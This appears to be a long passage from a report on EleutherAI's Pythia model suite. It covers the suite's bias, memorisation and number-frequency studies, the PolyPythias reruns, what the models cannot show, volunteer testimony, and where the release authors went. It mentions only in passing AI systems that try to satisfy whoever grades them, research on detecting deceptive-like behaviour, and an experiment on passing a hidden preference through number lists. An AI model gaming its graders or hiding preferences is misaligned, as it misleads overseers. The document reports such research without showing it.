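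They measured the effect with two tests. In WinoBias, the model is given a sentence, such as one about a mover asking a librarian where the books are, and chooses whether "him" or "her" could refer to the librarian. An unbiased model would pick the stereotyped pronoun half the time. In CrowS-Pairs, the model is given two versions of a sentence, and the score is how often it rates the more stereotyped one as more likely.

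On WinoBias, the change reduced stereotyped answers at every size. The 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposite. Bias measured on CrowS-Pairs also fell, mostly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. Scores on LAMBADA hardly fell, so the change had not made the models noticeably worse at language.

This is better evidence of cause than a comparison between two finished models, because only the pronouns changed. It isn't a way to make a fair model, since text that mentions almost no men is also unbalanced. The CrowS-Pairs scores also varied considerably during training, and the team could not say whether the bias itself was changing or the test was unreliable. To repeat the experiment, researchers have to email EleutherAI for the optimiser data, because only the data for the final step can be downloaded.

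### Does it matter when a model reads something?

Several of the Pythia authors thought of a transformer as adding new information to a store and reworking it during training. If so, a model should reproduce text seen late in training more readily than text seen early, which it has had longer to process. Developers could then protect private material by placing it early in the training data.

To test this, the team took the first 64 tokens of every sequence in the training data. They gave the model 32 tokens and counted the sequence as memorised if it produced the next 32 exactly. They then grouped the sequences, in training order, into batches of 512 and counted the memorised ones in each batch. If memorised sequences turn up at a constant average rate, whatever the point in training, the counts should follow a Poisson distribution,

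P(n) = λⁿ e^(−λ) / n!,

where λ is the average number per batch. With an average of 4, for instance, just under 2 per cent of batches should contain none at all.

For the 12-billion-parameter model, the observed counts matched this distribution very closely, with and without duplicates in the data. Biderman and colleagues concluded that the order of training has little effect on memorisation, and that developers cannot prevent a model from memorising sensitive text by placing it at the beginning or end of training. They still suggested placing it at the beginning, so that developers could notice any memorisation before the run finished.

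A good match rules out a strong trend but could easily miss a mild one. If λ rose steadily from 3.6 at the start of training to 4.4 at the end, an increase of over a fifth, the variance of the counts would be about 4.05. A true Poisson distribution with the same average has a variance of 4, and the difference would be too small to see on a graph.

*Hubble* (2025), which describes a newer suite of models built for studying memorisation, reports a different result. Its developers inserted sensitive passages into the training text at chosen stages and trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. The models forgot passages that appeared early and were not repeated. The *Hubble* researchers therefore recommend placing sensitive material early in training to protect against memorisation, which the Pythia team had said would not work.

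The experiments may not conflict. The passages a model memorises from ordinary text may often be ones that recur, such as licences and standard notices, so the model sees them at more than one point in training. Removing near-duplicate documents would not remove a paragraph that many different documents share. *Hubble* controlled when each passage appeared, so it is the better test of timing. But it ran that test only on 1-billion-parameter models. It also found that larger models memorise passages after fewer repetitions, so a large model might forget less.

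### Common numbers and rare ones

The remaining case study was about how often the terms in a question appear in a model's training data. Earlier researchers had found that fully trained models do better at arithmetic with numbers that are common in that data. Biderman and colleagues asked when this effect appears during training and in which model sizes.

They gave the models multiplication problems, with a first number from 0 to 99 and a second from 1 to 50, and counted how often each first number had appeared in the training text up to the checkpoint being tested. They compared accuracy on the most common tenth of first numbers with accuracy on the rarest tenth. The gaps below, in percentage points, are for prompts with four worked examples.

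| Training step | 160M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The gap grew very large in the two bigger models but hardly grew in the two smaller ones. The team also tested the models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and again only the larger ones improved much during training.

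Biderman and colleagues describe a "phase change" after step 65,000, when models of 2.8 billion parameters or more begin to show a link between frequency and accuracy. The multiplication results don't fit that description well, because both larger models were already about 30 points more accurate on common numbers than on rare ones at step 39,000, and the gap in the largest model widened at every checkpoint. Common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply, so frequency may not account for all of the difference. The smaller models rarely got any answers right, so any gap in their accuracy had to be small.

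*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) takes up the same subject with larger models. The researchers tracked models as they learned to compare things, such as the areas of two countries, and found a phase in which the models rely on how often each name occurs in text. By training models on controlled data, they traced this phase to the unequal frequency of names. They then looked for it in OLMo-2, a suite from the Allen Institute for AI with open data and checkpoints, at sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters. The smaller models did not learn the country task reliably, so the researchers ran the full set of nine comparisons on the 32-billion-parameter model, which is more than twice the size of the largest Pythia model.

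### Ten versions of the same model

Training starts from random weights and shuffled text, and a number called the seed determines both. Biderman and colleagues used the seed 1234 for every run because it was the default in their code, so a result from one run might reflect luck. They had considered repeating the runs but estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the smaller ones. Oskar van der Wal, who had worked on the pronoun study, began the project as an intern at EleutherAI. The team trained nine more versions of each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. These 45 runs added about 7,000 checkpoints. (EleutherAI had introduced the 14- and 31-million-parameter sizes in 2023, at the request of alignment researchers working on sparse autoencoders.)

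Most runs of the same size reached similar scores and improved at similar times. The models improved little before step 1,000. Over the next 9,000 steps, they did most of their learning about grammar and word meaning, as measured by small classifiers that the team trained on the models' activations. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the scores of the four smaller sizes fell on some tests, which fits earlier reports that very small models get worse late in training.

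Similar scores can hide different answers. The team measured agreement between versions with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is how often two models give the same answer and c is how often they would do so by chance. On two science tests, kappa rose to about 0.7 near step 1,000 and then fell to about 0.5. If there are four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to about 62 per cent of questions. Anyone who examines why one Pythia model got a particular question right may be studying something that another version of it lacks.

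In two of the 50 runs, both of 410-million-parameter models (seeds 3 and 4), the loss suddenly jumped. To find out whether the problem could be detected early from the weights, the team used a statistical method that sorts checkpoints into five states according to measurements such as the average size and spread of the weights. Normal runs passed through the states in order, but these two entered one state too early, skipped the next and later returned to an earlier one. They began to deviate well before their test scores dropped.

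For the 410-million-parameter models, the sequence of states accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in final scores, mostly because two of the ten runs went very badly. For the 160-million-parameter models, where no run failed, it accounted for 3 per cent. The method also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to make a reliable prediction, by which time a developer would have spent most of the money. An early warning would have been more useful to engineers, but the team left that to later work.

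Van der Wal and colleagues also ran gender bias tests, including CrowS-Pairs, and found that the results varied considerably between seeds. They attributed this to poor tests rather than real differences between the models. This weakens the pronoun study's CrowS-Pairs results, which came from one seed per size. The shift on WinoBias is harder to dismiss because it appeared at all four sizes.

### Who did the work

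Stella Biderman had wanted to build a suite like this for some time. The project's code repository dates from December 2021, when GPT-NeoX-20B was still training. During the lull of 2022, she opened a channel for it, "interpretability-over-time", on the EleutherAI server. She believed people came to the server to be near active research. Phang and colleagues wrote that year that they knew of no other major lab doing its research mainly in public.

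Hailey Schoelkopf and Shivanshu Purohit did much of the work to finish the models. Purohit was an established member, while Schoelkopf was a newcomer whom Biderman had met through BigScience, a large international project that built an open language model. Stability AI paid for the computing, and Biderman helped contributors find funding to work for EleutherAI part-time.

The paper has 13 authors, and its appendix lists their contributions. Schoelkopf trained the models, converted and uploaded all the checkpoints, and planned the pronoun study. Purohit and Quentin Anthony made the code faster and advised on settings. Biderman designed the memorisation study, which USVSN Sai Prashanth ran, and the frequency study, which Lintang Sutawika ran. Herbie Bradley, Mohammad Aflah Khan and van der Wal worked on the bias tests. Kyle O'Brien and Eric Hallahan ran evaluations, Aviya Skowron wrote the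 documentation, and Edward Raff advised.

Only five of Pythia's 13 authors had also co-written the GPT-NeoX-20B paper: Biderman, Anthony, Hallahan, Prashanth and Purohit. EleutherAI therefore had a largely new set of researchers on Pythia.

The division of labour also limits what each of them can have learned from the project. Schoelkopf, who trained the 16 models and then retrained them, got far more practice at pretraining than anyone else. Purohit and Anthony worked on the training code. Most of the others analysed or tested models, and so learned how to plan an experiment but not how to keep a training run going. Both kinds of experience are useful for safety research on pretraining.

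Pythia did bring people back. By early 2023 nearly a dozen people were writing interpretability papers in Pythia's channel and a related project's channel, and EleutherAI had to add more channels. Nora Belrose, who now heads interpretability there, first became involved after a friend mentioned the research in Pythia's channel, but this depended on there being a project to join. New funding may also have helped bring people back, as may Biderman's success in persuading two well-known members to run projects on the server.

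### Why people used these checkpoints

The difference in size probably mattered most. GPT-NeoX-20B takes about 40 gigabytes just to store, and few university researchers in 2022 had a machine that could run it. The smallest Pythia model takes about 140 megabytes and runs on a laptop. A student can try an idea on that model in an afternoon and, if the idea works, move to a larger one.

Researchers also had to ask for the GPT-NeoX-20B checkpoints, whereas anyone can load a Pythia checkpoint through a widely used software library by giving the model's name and a step number. Checkpoints from one large model show how that model changed during training, but Pythia's eight sizes and record of the training text also let researchers study whether the change depends on the model's size and what text it had been trained on. The three case studies gave newcomers experiments to copy.

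Timing and publicity may also have helped. EleutherAI was announcing its work more actively by December 2022, and interpretability was attracting more researchers. EleutherAI also counted requests for the GPT-NeoX-20B checkpoints when they had been available for only about a year, and the group was nearly dormant for part of that year.

People outside EleutherAI soon did most of the research using Pythia. EleutherAI's list of studies that relied on Pythia, last substantially revised in 2024, has 27 entries, and EleutherAI marks five of them as its own. The subjects include privacy attacks, arithmetic and the effect of single documents on a finished model. Researchers at EleutherAI and in universities have also used Pythia to develop interpretability methods, such as sparse autoencoders and the tuned lens, which shows a model's provisional prediction at each layer.

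Downloads are a poorer guide because automatic software tests can download a small model thousands of times. EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M*, the documentation page for the smallest of the original models, shows 526,447 downloads in a month, but the number of people is certainly much lower. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* page shows about 1,000 to 1,500 downloads for each of the extra versions of the 14-million-parameter model. Few people would want those except to study the effect of the seed.

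### What the models cannot show

Pythia's largest model has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of English, while OLMo-2's 7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Even the best Pythia model does badly on anything that requires reasoning. On LogiQA, a multiple-choice logic test with four options per question, it scored 22.4 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. Researchers cannot use Pythia to study how an ability develops if its models never acquire that ability.

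Pythia has also had no post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. EleutherAI warns that the models will not respond as ChatGPT does and are not suitable for use with the public. Many of safety researchers' concerns in 2026 are about systems that carry out long tasks or try to satisfy whoever grades them, and those behaviors come largely from post-training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), for example, uses Pythia and OLMo to follow changes in models' internal representations through pretraining, and finds three phases. To study what happens after pretraining, the researchers had to switch to Tülu, a set of 8-billion-parameter models with checkpoints from each stage of post-training.

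A Pythia checkpoint from halfway through training also differs from a finished model trained on half as much data. The learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak by the end of the run, but halfway through it is still at about 55 per cent of the peak. A model trained for half as long would have completed its own decay, and the small adjustments at the end improve performance. *EvoLM* (2025) compares models trained in full on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at those points from a run of 160 billion. The checkpoints did worse. A study that uses Pythia's checkpoints to stand in for shorter training runs will therefore underestimate what those runs could achieve.

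Whether findings about Pythia hold for other models depends on the finding. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints from models including all the Pythia sizes, a set of GPT-2 models, and small models of two non-transformer types. All the models went through the same stages. At first their predictions mostly reflected how common each word is, then which pairs of words go together, then longer and longer sequences. These simple patterns and how close a word's meaning is to its context accounted for up to 98 per cent of the variation in the probabilities that the models gave to words. The result covers very different designs, but not models above 12 billion parameters, and predicting ordinary words is very different from planning or deceiving.

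Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, studied skills instead. They gave models from four families 91 small tasks, such as copying a word, naming a country's capital or translating a word and then reversing it, and recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy. They then compared the order in which skills appeared, using a correlation that is 1 when two models learn everything in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model had correlations of 0.83 to 0.90 with models from the other families. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model had correlations of 0.64 to 0.84, the lowest with OLMo-2's 13-billion-parameter model, the largest in the study.

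The largest Pythia model is a fair guide to the order in which newer models of similar size learn simple skills, and the smaller ones are a rougher guide. The agreement in order was much weaker when Liu and colleagues instead counted a skill as learned once a model reached a given fraction of its own best score. They argue that this definition is misleading, because a weak model can reach most of its best score while still being bad at the task.

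Other behaviours may appear only in longer runs. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) studies two newer families, OLMo 3 and Apertus, with up to 70 billion parameters. In one test, researchers showed the models examples with the labels reversed, so that a favourable review counted as negative, and checked whether they would follow the examples or rely on what they had memorised. The models switched back and forth between the two during pretraining, while their scores on common tests stayed stable. OLMo 3's 32-billion-parameter model generalised better after 4.5 trillion tokens than after 4.9 trillion. Pythia's runs stop at about 300 billion tokens, so a researcher who had only Pythia could not have observed this.

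Researchers still use the suite. *Learning to Read Out* (October 2026) studies the last part of a model, which turns its internal numbers into a score for each token. It uses the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model for its main results, then checks them on the 6.9-billion-parameter one and on OLMo-2. Twenty of the 32 Pythia checkpoints it follows come from the first 10,000 training steps.

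## Testimony: what participants say they learned

The evidence of what EleutherAI's contributors learned is mostly their own testimony. Three of the group's posts contain 19 short statements by members. Ten are in its first-year retrospective (EleutherAI, 2021), and eight are in a 2023 retrospective, for which EleutherAI asked some members to reflect on the past year. The other is Connor Leahy's farewell, in the post where EleutherAI announced that it was becoming an institute and invited donations.

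EleutherAI chose whom to ask for the 2023 collection, and none of the 19 statements mentions a failed project or wasted time. Neither retrospective includes a statement from Sid Black, Ben Wang, Aran Komatsuzaki or Quentin Anthony, who had more experience training large models than most contributors.

### Skills

About eight of the statements credit EleutherAI with giving participants skills or experience, though few name the skill. Leahy thanked the group for friendships and skills, but did not say which skills. In 2021 he had written of purpose, companionship and hope, without mentioning skills. Yet in an interview from the same period, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033*, he said that a project begun for fun had raised interesting engineering problems, and that the group had learned a lot from working with large models. He seems to have credited different things on different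 occasions, so people who don't mention skills may still have gained some.

Some members were more specific about what they learned. Laurence Golding, a web developer, spent a month collecting and processing data, and learned how much tedious work goes into a published paper and how often machine-learning methods fail on a new dataset. A member who signed as Orz had used older text-processing techniques, such as weighted word counts, and learned about transformers on the server. The team behind a project called CARP said they learned to manage open-source projects at a scale they thought few doctoral students ever get to try. Eric Hallahan, then an undergraduate, went from silently reading the channels to helping with the early GPT-NeoX code, writing papers and running the website in a little over five months.

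None of the 19 participants says EleutherAI taught them to train a large language model. This is partly because of who wrote the statements and when they wrote them. Golding's statement, for example, covers only data work, but by early 2022 Golding had also run experiments on position embeddings and helped to evaluate GPT-NeoX-20B.

Hailey Schoelkopf wrote in the 2023 retrospective that she had learned "a ton" within months, because people shared their knowledge with her as long as she was willing to learn. By then she had trained the first version of the Pythia suite. She attributed her involvement largely to luck. But she had met Stella Biderman through the BigScience language-model project, so she may have arrived with some of the relevant skills. She doesn't say what she learned at BigScience and what she learned at EleutherAI.

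Wes Brown already knew high-performance computing and networking, his main skill, when he came across GPT-Neo while looking for AI storytelling software. He then programmed for Anlatan, a company whose writing product ran on EleutherAI's models, and helped with the InfiniBand network for GPT-NeoX-20B, which had given the volunteers so much trouble. This work led him to design goose.ai, a service for running large models, and to what he called "a very interesting career shift into machine learning infrastructure".

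EleutherAI gave Brown a new field in which to use what he knew, but that field was not safety. The GPT-NeoX-20B paper does not list him among its 17 authors. Tracing careers from author lists alone would miss him, and perhaps others who did essential work on the machines.

### Friends, experts and computers

Shivanshu Purohit said that EleutherAI had vastly increased his understanding of deep learning. He also credited friends who helped him find stable work and conversations that first made him focus on AI safety. Of the 19 statements, only his describes turning to safety because of the group. If building models had commonly had that effect, more of the builders might have mentioned it, though as far as the posts show, EleutherAI didn't ask them about it directly.

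Most of the writers praised the community. Jason Phang, a doctoral student, said the server had replaced conversations around the office water cooler during the pandemic. Gabriel Syme, a self-described novice, valued being able to talk directly to experts. A member called TurnTrout had made several real friends. People could evidently contribute and get to know other members without knowing how to train a model. Janko Prester, a front-end developer, got onto projects because machine-learning engineers needed JavaScript and hated writing it.

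Nora Belrose made the strongest claim for access, saying that EleutherAI's computers and volunteers had let her do a lot of work she "definitely couldn't have done otherwise". That work began with the tuned lens, which Biderman, Igor Ostrovsky and a member known as nostalgebraist had developed in early 2022. The project stalled because Ostrovsky started a company and the others were busy. Belrose took it over, and it grew into several projects, including one on detecting "deceptive-like" behaviour in models.

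The CARP team similarly thought its experience of managing projects would have been nearly impossible to get elsewhere. Belrose credits machines and colleagues, but doesn't say where she got the skill to make use of them. A university or company could in principle have provided both the machines and the colleagues, though perhaps not to her at that moment.

EleutherAI now emphasises access when it describes its own work. According to EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community*, publishing models and code is not enough, because researchers also need computing power, mentors and a chance to lead. The institute says it has more than 150 community researchers and has distributed over $1 million to community projects.

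### Learning in public

Phang and colleagues described in 2022 how newcomers were supposed to learn. Anyone who joined the server could read everything except a few administrative channels. Members held nearly all their research discussions in writing, so a newcomer could look up how a team had reached a decision. The tone was informal, and people posted implementation details, half-supported guesses and failed experiments. Published papers usually leave out the failures, which are often what a beginner most needs to see.

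Projects started with one person trying an idea alone, recruiting others if it looked promising, and asking for shared GPUs once the plan was clear. The project might then get its own channel. Other members read it as an informal newsletter and could offer to track down a fault. New researchers could therefore join existing work before proposing their own. Belrose took a similar route, finishing someone else's idea before branching out.

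Phang and colleagues report that some people with little background in computer science and no knowledge of research became core contributors, or led projects, "within a matter of weeks". They call this anecdotal and give no names or numbers. All five were members who wrote to encourage other groups to work in public, which gave them a reason to remember the successes. The claim is plausible for some kinds of work, since Golding was processing data within a month of arriving and Hallahan was contributing to GPT-NeoX within six months.

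A newcomer may also have led a project after a few weeks because EleutherAI was short of leaders. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects, including one from EleutherAI. This developer said that when people suggest a project and EleutherAI has no one available for it, the staff ask whether they would like to run it themselves. This is an unusual opportunity for a beginner, but the offer doesn't show that the person has already learned to lead a project.

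The same developer said that outsiders rarely contribute to the GPT-NeoX training code because it takes too much expertise. Those who do mostly use it professionally, in universities or companies. EleutherAI's core team keeps the final say over both that code and the evaluation harness, since dozens of organisations or teams rely on the training code and thousands on the harness. As Linåker and colleagues describe it, EleutherAI's openness to newcomers applies mainly to research projects. A newcomer who wants to learn pretraining by working on the training code faces a much higher barrier, probably higher than Hallahan faced in early 2021, when the code was new and had few users.

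This interview is more useful than the anniversary statements because outside researchers asked the questions and also asked people at other projects similar ones. It is still one person's account, and that person speaks for EleutherAI, not for the volunteers who tried to contribute and couldn't.

### Reading groups

People could also learn about safety on the server without joining a project. Conversations about safety and interpretability at EleutherAI increased markedly in late 2021 and early 2022. Members ran an interpretability reading group, which looked for new papers and invited their authors to present them. For beginners, they ran a modified version of researcher Richard Ngo's alignment curriculum. Phang and colleagues trace this course to AGI Safety Fundamentals, a programme that began in Cambridge.

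Some members also won prizes or honourable mentions in a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report information it has learned even when its training encourages it not to. Entrants proposed ideas, so they could do well without having trained a model. EleutherAI doesn't say how many people attended the reading groups or finished the course.

The podcast Clearer Thinking (2023) introduced Leahy as the founder of a community that had been a gateway for people interested in machine learning to improve their skills and learn about alignment. Podcast guests often supply their own biographies, so this may well be Leahy's description. It fits the reading groups at least as well as the training runs. Someone who came to the server for GPT-Neo and stayed for the alignment course would fit the description, but the engineering would have contributed little to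 their later safety career.

### Why volunteers left

EleutherAI says it taught its volunteers highly paid skills, then asked them to continue working without pay. Many took paid jobs. Biderman also had offers from language-model companies, but turned them down because she wanted to keep working on open-source AI.

Companies were willing to hire former volunteers, which is indirect evidence that the volunteers learned something valuable. But their reputation, or ability they already had, could also explain the offers. EleutherAI doesn't compare what members could do or earn before and after they joined.

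According to the 2023 retrospective, Leahy and others had found it impossible to get unpaid people to do boring things they didn't want to do. He wanted a more structured organisation and co-founded Conjecture. Louis Castricato, who had led research on learning from human preferences, found a single Discord channel too limiting and set up CarperAI to do that research on a larger scale.

Other volunteers drifted off. Phang and colleagues say that members would begin a project with enthusiasm, then do less and less, and deliver work late or not at all. Their teammates had to wait or do the work themselves. The retrospectives include no account by anyone who left this way. Some may have learned enough to move on, and others may have found the server chaotic or the work too hard. Horace He, a researcher who stayed, wrote in 2021 that those who stuck around had nothing in common except an interest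 in advancing AI research. By that description, the volunteers who stayed to give testimony were already the more motivated ones.

### The Summer of Open AI Research

By 2025, many people without research experience were joining EleutherAI's server to help, and members no longer thought open channels were enough to get them started. In response, they organised the Summer of Open AI Research (SOAR) at short notice and without a budget. EleutherAI's *Summer of Open Science* (2025) invited entry-level researchers to spend August working with experienced mentors.

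EleutherAI published a retrospective on the programme in May 2026. The organisers had expected about 100 applications for 12 projects and received more than 500. Two of the projects stopped after the first week. Of the 142 people accepted, 43 were no longer active at the end, some perhaps because their project had closed. EleutherAI considered keeping 70 per cent a good result and expected to keep a smaller share the following year. It reports that those who finished were satisfied, but does not report what the other 43 thought.

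The programme led to at least four workshop papers, which were the first publication for most of the participants involved. The papers have 27 authors, including any mentors, so at most about one in five of the people accepted to the programme had co-written one by May 2026. The papers cover piano music, audio compression, spatial reasoning in models that handle images, and a method for reducing false statements by language models. Only the last is close to safety research. Other projects produced a software package or a website, and more papers were on the way.

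Five participants gave testimonials. Eryawan P. Y. listed specific skills: reading papers critically, designing experiments systematically, and knowing when to ask the right questions. This describes skill more clearly than most of the 19 statements by EleutherAI's members. Another participant, who worked in industry, valued the people he met and a better understanding of academic research. The participant who credited SOAR with making him look like a serious researcher became a fellow at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He joined a theoretical research group there, and his existing strong background in mathematics may have mattered more than a month's project.

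EleutherAI lengthened the programme to five weeks in 2026, and projects take 6 to 30 hours a week. Anyone may apply, and a central aim is to give people outside academia their first experience of research. But nearly all the projects require Python, and many require experience with PyTorch, the library most researchers use to build neural networks, so the least prepared newcomers in the 2022 paper's anecdote might not get in.

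Participants mostly study or adapt models that someone else has trained. One project uses the PolyPythias, the repeated Pythia runs with different random seeds. EleutherAI had finished pretraining these models before the participants arrived. Participants fine-tune some of them to prefer a particular animal, have them generate lists of numbers, and test whether other models trained on the numbers pick up the same preference. They then look for a link between this effect and the order of the models' pretraining data.

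## Career records: where the 27 authors of the model releases went

Author lists are a fairer starting point than testimony because they also include people who left quietly. GPT-Neo has five authors, GPT-J has two, GPT-NeoX-20B has 17 and Pythia has 13. Nine people appear on more than one list, so the 37 entries represent 27 people.

### The 27 authors

In the table, "afterwards" means after the last of the four releases that a person worked on. The date in brackets is the date of the source, and the person may have changed jobs since. The last column sorts people by the type of work in their latest confirmed job, because people with the same employer may do different work. For example, Leo Gao and Ben Wang both joined OpenAI, Gao for alignment research and Wang for research on language models.

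"Not traced" means nobody has looked up the person's later jobs for this table. Many of these people probably have public profiles. "Unknown" means a search found no answer, or the evidence does not settle what kind of work the person does.

| Name | Release | Role | First employer afterwards | Latest confirmed employer | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stella Biderman | GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX-20B, Pythia | Lead scientist, project leader | EleutherAI | EleutherAI (December 2026) | Other: runs the institute |
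| Sid Black | GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX-20B | Lead developer | Conjecture | UK AI Security Institute (undated) | Safety |
| Leo Gao | GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX-20B | Evaluations, tokeniser, alignment section | OpenAI | OpenAI (2023) | Safety |
| Connor Leahy | GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX-20B | Alignment section | Conjecture | ControlAI (undated) | Safety |
| Phil Wang | GPT-Neo | Co-author | Not traced | Not traced | Unknown |
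| Ben Wang | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B | GPT-J's code, other engineering | OpenAI | OpenAI (2023) | Model building |
| Aran Komatsuzaki | GPT-J | Proposal and design | Not traced | Not traced | Unknown |
| Quentin Anthony | GPT-NeoX-20B, Pythia | Training code | EleutherAI | EleutherAI (December 2026) | Infrastructure |
| Laurence Golding | GPT-NeoX-20B | Position embeddings, evaluations | Not traced | Not traced | Unknown |
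| Eric Hallahan | GPT-NeoX-20B, Pythia | Training code, evaluations | Panverse Robotics | Panverse Robotics, since dissolved (undated) | Other: 3D graphics |
| Horace He | GPT-NeoX-20B | Evaluations | Not traced | Thinking Machines Lab (September 2025) | Infrastructure |
| Kyle McDonell | GPT-NeoX-20B | Alignment section | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jason Phang | GPT-NeoX-20B | Tokeniser experiments | Not traced | Not traced | Unknown |
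| Michael Pieler | GPT-NeoX-20B | Position embeddings | Not traced | Not traced | Unknown |
| USVSN Sai Prashanth | GPT-NeoX-20B, Pythia | Engineering, memorisation study | Not traced | Not traced | Unknown |
| Shivanshu Purohit | GPT-NeoX-20B, Pythia | Evaluations, training code | EleutherAI | EleutherAI (March 2023) | Other: helped run the institute |
| Laria Reynolds | GPT-NeoX-20B | Alignment section | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
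| Jonathan Tow | GPT-NeoX-20B | Evaluations | Not traced | Stability AI (2024) | Model building |
| Samuel Weinbach | GPT-NeoX-20B | Training code, scaling experiments | Not traced | Not traced | Unknown |
| Hailey Schoelkopf | Pythia | Trained the models | EleutherAI | Anthropic (undated) | Unknown |
| Herbie Bradley | Pythia | Bias tests | Not traced | Not traced | Unknown |
| Kyle O'Brien | Pythia | Evaluations | Not traced | Geodesic Research (undated) | Safety |
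| Mohammad Aflah Khan | Pythia | Bias tests | Not traced | EleutherAI (December 2026) | Infrastructure |
| Edward Raff | Pythia | Adviser | Not traced | Not traced | Unknown |
| Aviya Skowron | Pythia | Documentation | EleutherAI | EleutherAI (December 2026) | Other: policy |
| Lintang Sutawika | Pythia | Frequency study | Not traced | Not traced | Unknown |
| Oskar van der Wal | Pythia | Bias tests | Not traced | Not traced | Unknown |

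The table puts four people in safety, five in model building or infrastructure and four in other work. The remaining 14 are unknown.

Paper affiliations fill few of the gaps because they show where someone was when the paper came out, not where they went next. *Pythia* lists Bradley at Cambridge, Sutawika at the company Datasaur.ai, van der Wal at the University of Amsterdam, and Raff at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, where Biderman also worked. Van der Wal later interned at EleutherAI, but that doesn't show where his career went.

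### The four in safety

Three of the four founded EleutherAI. After Conjecture, Leahy moved to ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI systems. That is safety work, but it depends more on persuasion and political contacts than on the ability to train a model.

Sid Black went to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. His MATS profile describes him as a research scientist who builds tests of how far AI systems can act on their own. The profile may be nearly two years out of date, because it uses the institute's old name, the AI Safety Institute, which the government dropped in February 2025.

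EleutherAI wrote that Gao went to OpenAI "to continue his work on his alignment research agenda", so he already had an agenda when he took the job. It also recalled that it was poorly placed to do alignment research in 2022, apart from interpretability, because many of its alignment researchers had left for Conjecture and OpenAI. By this account they were alignment researchers before they left, which fits the idea that people already interested in safety went on to safety jobs, but it doesn't show whether they had that interest before they joined the server.

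Kyle O'Brien is the only one of the four who didn't found EleutherAI. For Pythia, he ran some of the standard tests on models that Hailey Schoelkopf had trained. He says on his profile that he is building Geodesic Research, a laboratory for safety research that needs a lot of computing power, and that the work often involves long training runs. He is therefore using a kind of experience that EleutherAI could offer, although his own part in Pythia was testing.

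O'Brien (2025) called that summer's ERA fellowship, a Cambridge programme for people starting out in AI safety, "my gateway into pursuing AGI safety research full-time". He doesn't credit EleutherAI with his change of career. His time there may have helped him win the fellowship or do well in it, but he took it up two years after the Pythia paper and had also worked at Microsoft at some point, so several other things could have prepared him.

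### A possible fifth

Schoelkopf is the hardest person to classify. A list of acknowledgements on a Princeton University website gives her employer as Anthropic but not her role. Anthropic trains models, sells them and studies their safety, and her experience would suit any of the three.

According to her résumé (2024), Schoelkopf became a research scientist at EleutherAI in September 2022, while she was still studying computer science and mathematics at Yale. EleutherAI released the first Pythia models that December. So within four months of starting, she had trained a suite of language models on as many as 256 chips at once. She may have learned some of this at BigScience, but few undergraduates had that kind of practice.

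She stayed after graduating. By September 2024 she was also one of the two lead maintainers of the evaluation harness and had led the large-scale training for other research projects. The résumé still lists her at EleutherAI then, so she joined Anthropic later. She did two more years of work between Pythia and the move, so an employer who valued her skills would have had much more than Pythia to go on.

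### The model builders

Ben Wang made the simplest move, from writing GPT-J's code to language-model research at OpenAI. Quentin Anthony worked on the training code for both GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia and is now EleutherAI's head of high-performance computing, according to EleutherAI's staff page. That job is even closer to his earlier work than Wang's is to his. Both jobs are among the closest matches in the table to a person's work on a release, and neither is in safety.

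Mohammad Aflah Khan was at the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology in Delhi when he worked on Pythia's bias tests. He has since joined the EleutherAI team that maintains evaluation software, open datasets and training code. The team serves researchers of all kinds, and some of its products are useful to safety researchers.

Jonathan Tow helped evaluate GPT-NeoX-20B. His Hugging Face activity shows that he worked on Stability AI's language models in 2024, and he co-wrote the technical report on one of them, the 1.6-billion-parameter Stable LM 2.

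Horace He, another of the evaluators, was at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab by September 2025. His work there shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as safety research. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, He asked why a language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when it always picks the most probable token. He sent one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

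The answers varied because a computer rounds as it adds, so the order in which it adds a long list of numbers can slightly change the total. On a shared server, that order depends on how many requests the machine is processing together. He rewrote the code to keep the order fixed, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a test on a smaller model, the new code took 42 seconds to process a batch of requests, up from 26.

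The table lists this work as infrastructure because its aim was to make models run predictably for everyone. It would also help safety researchers tell whether a model's behaviour changed because of an experiment or only because the server was busy. A looser definition of safety work would include much engineering of this sort, which would raise the share counted as safety.

### Everyone else with a known job

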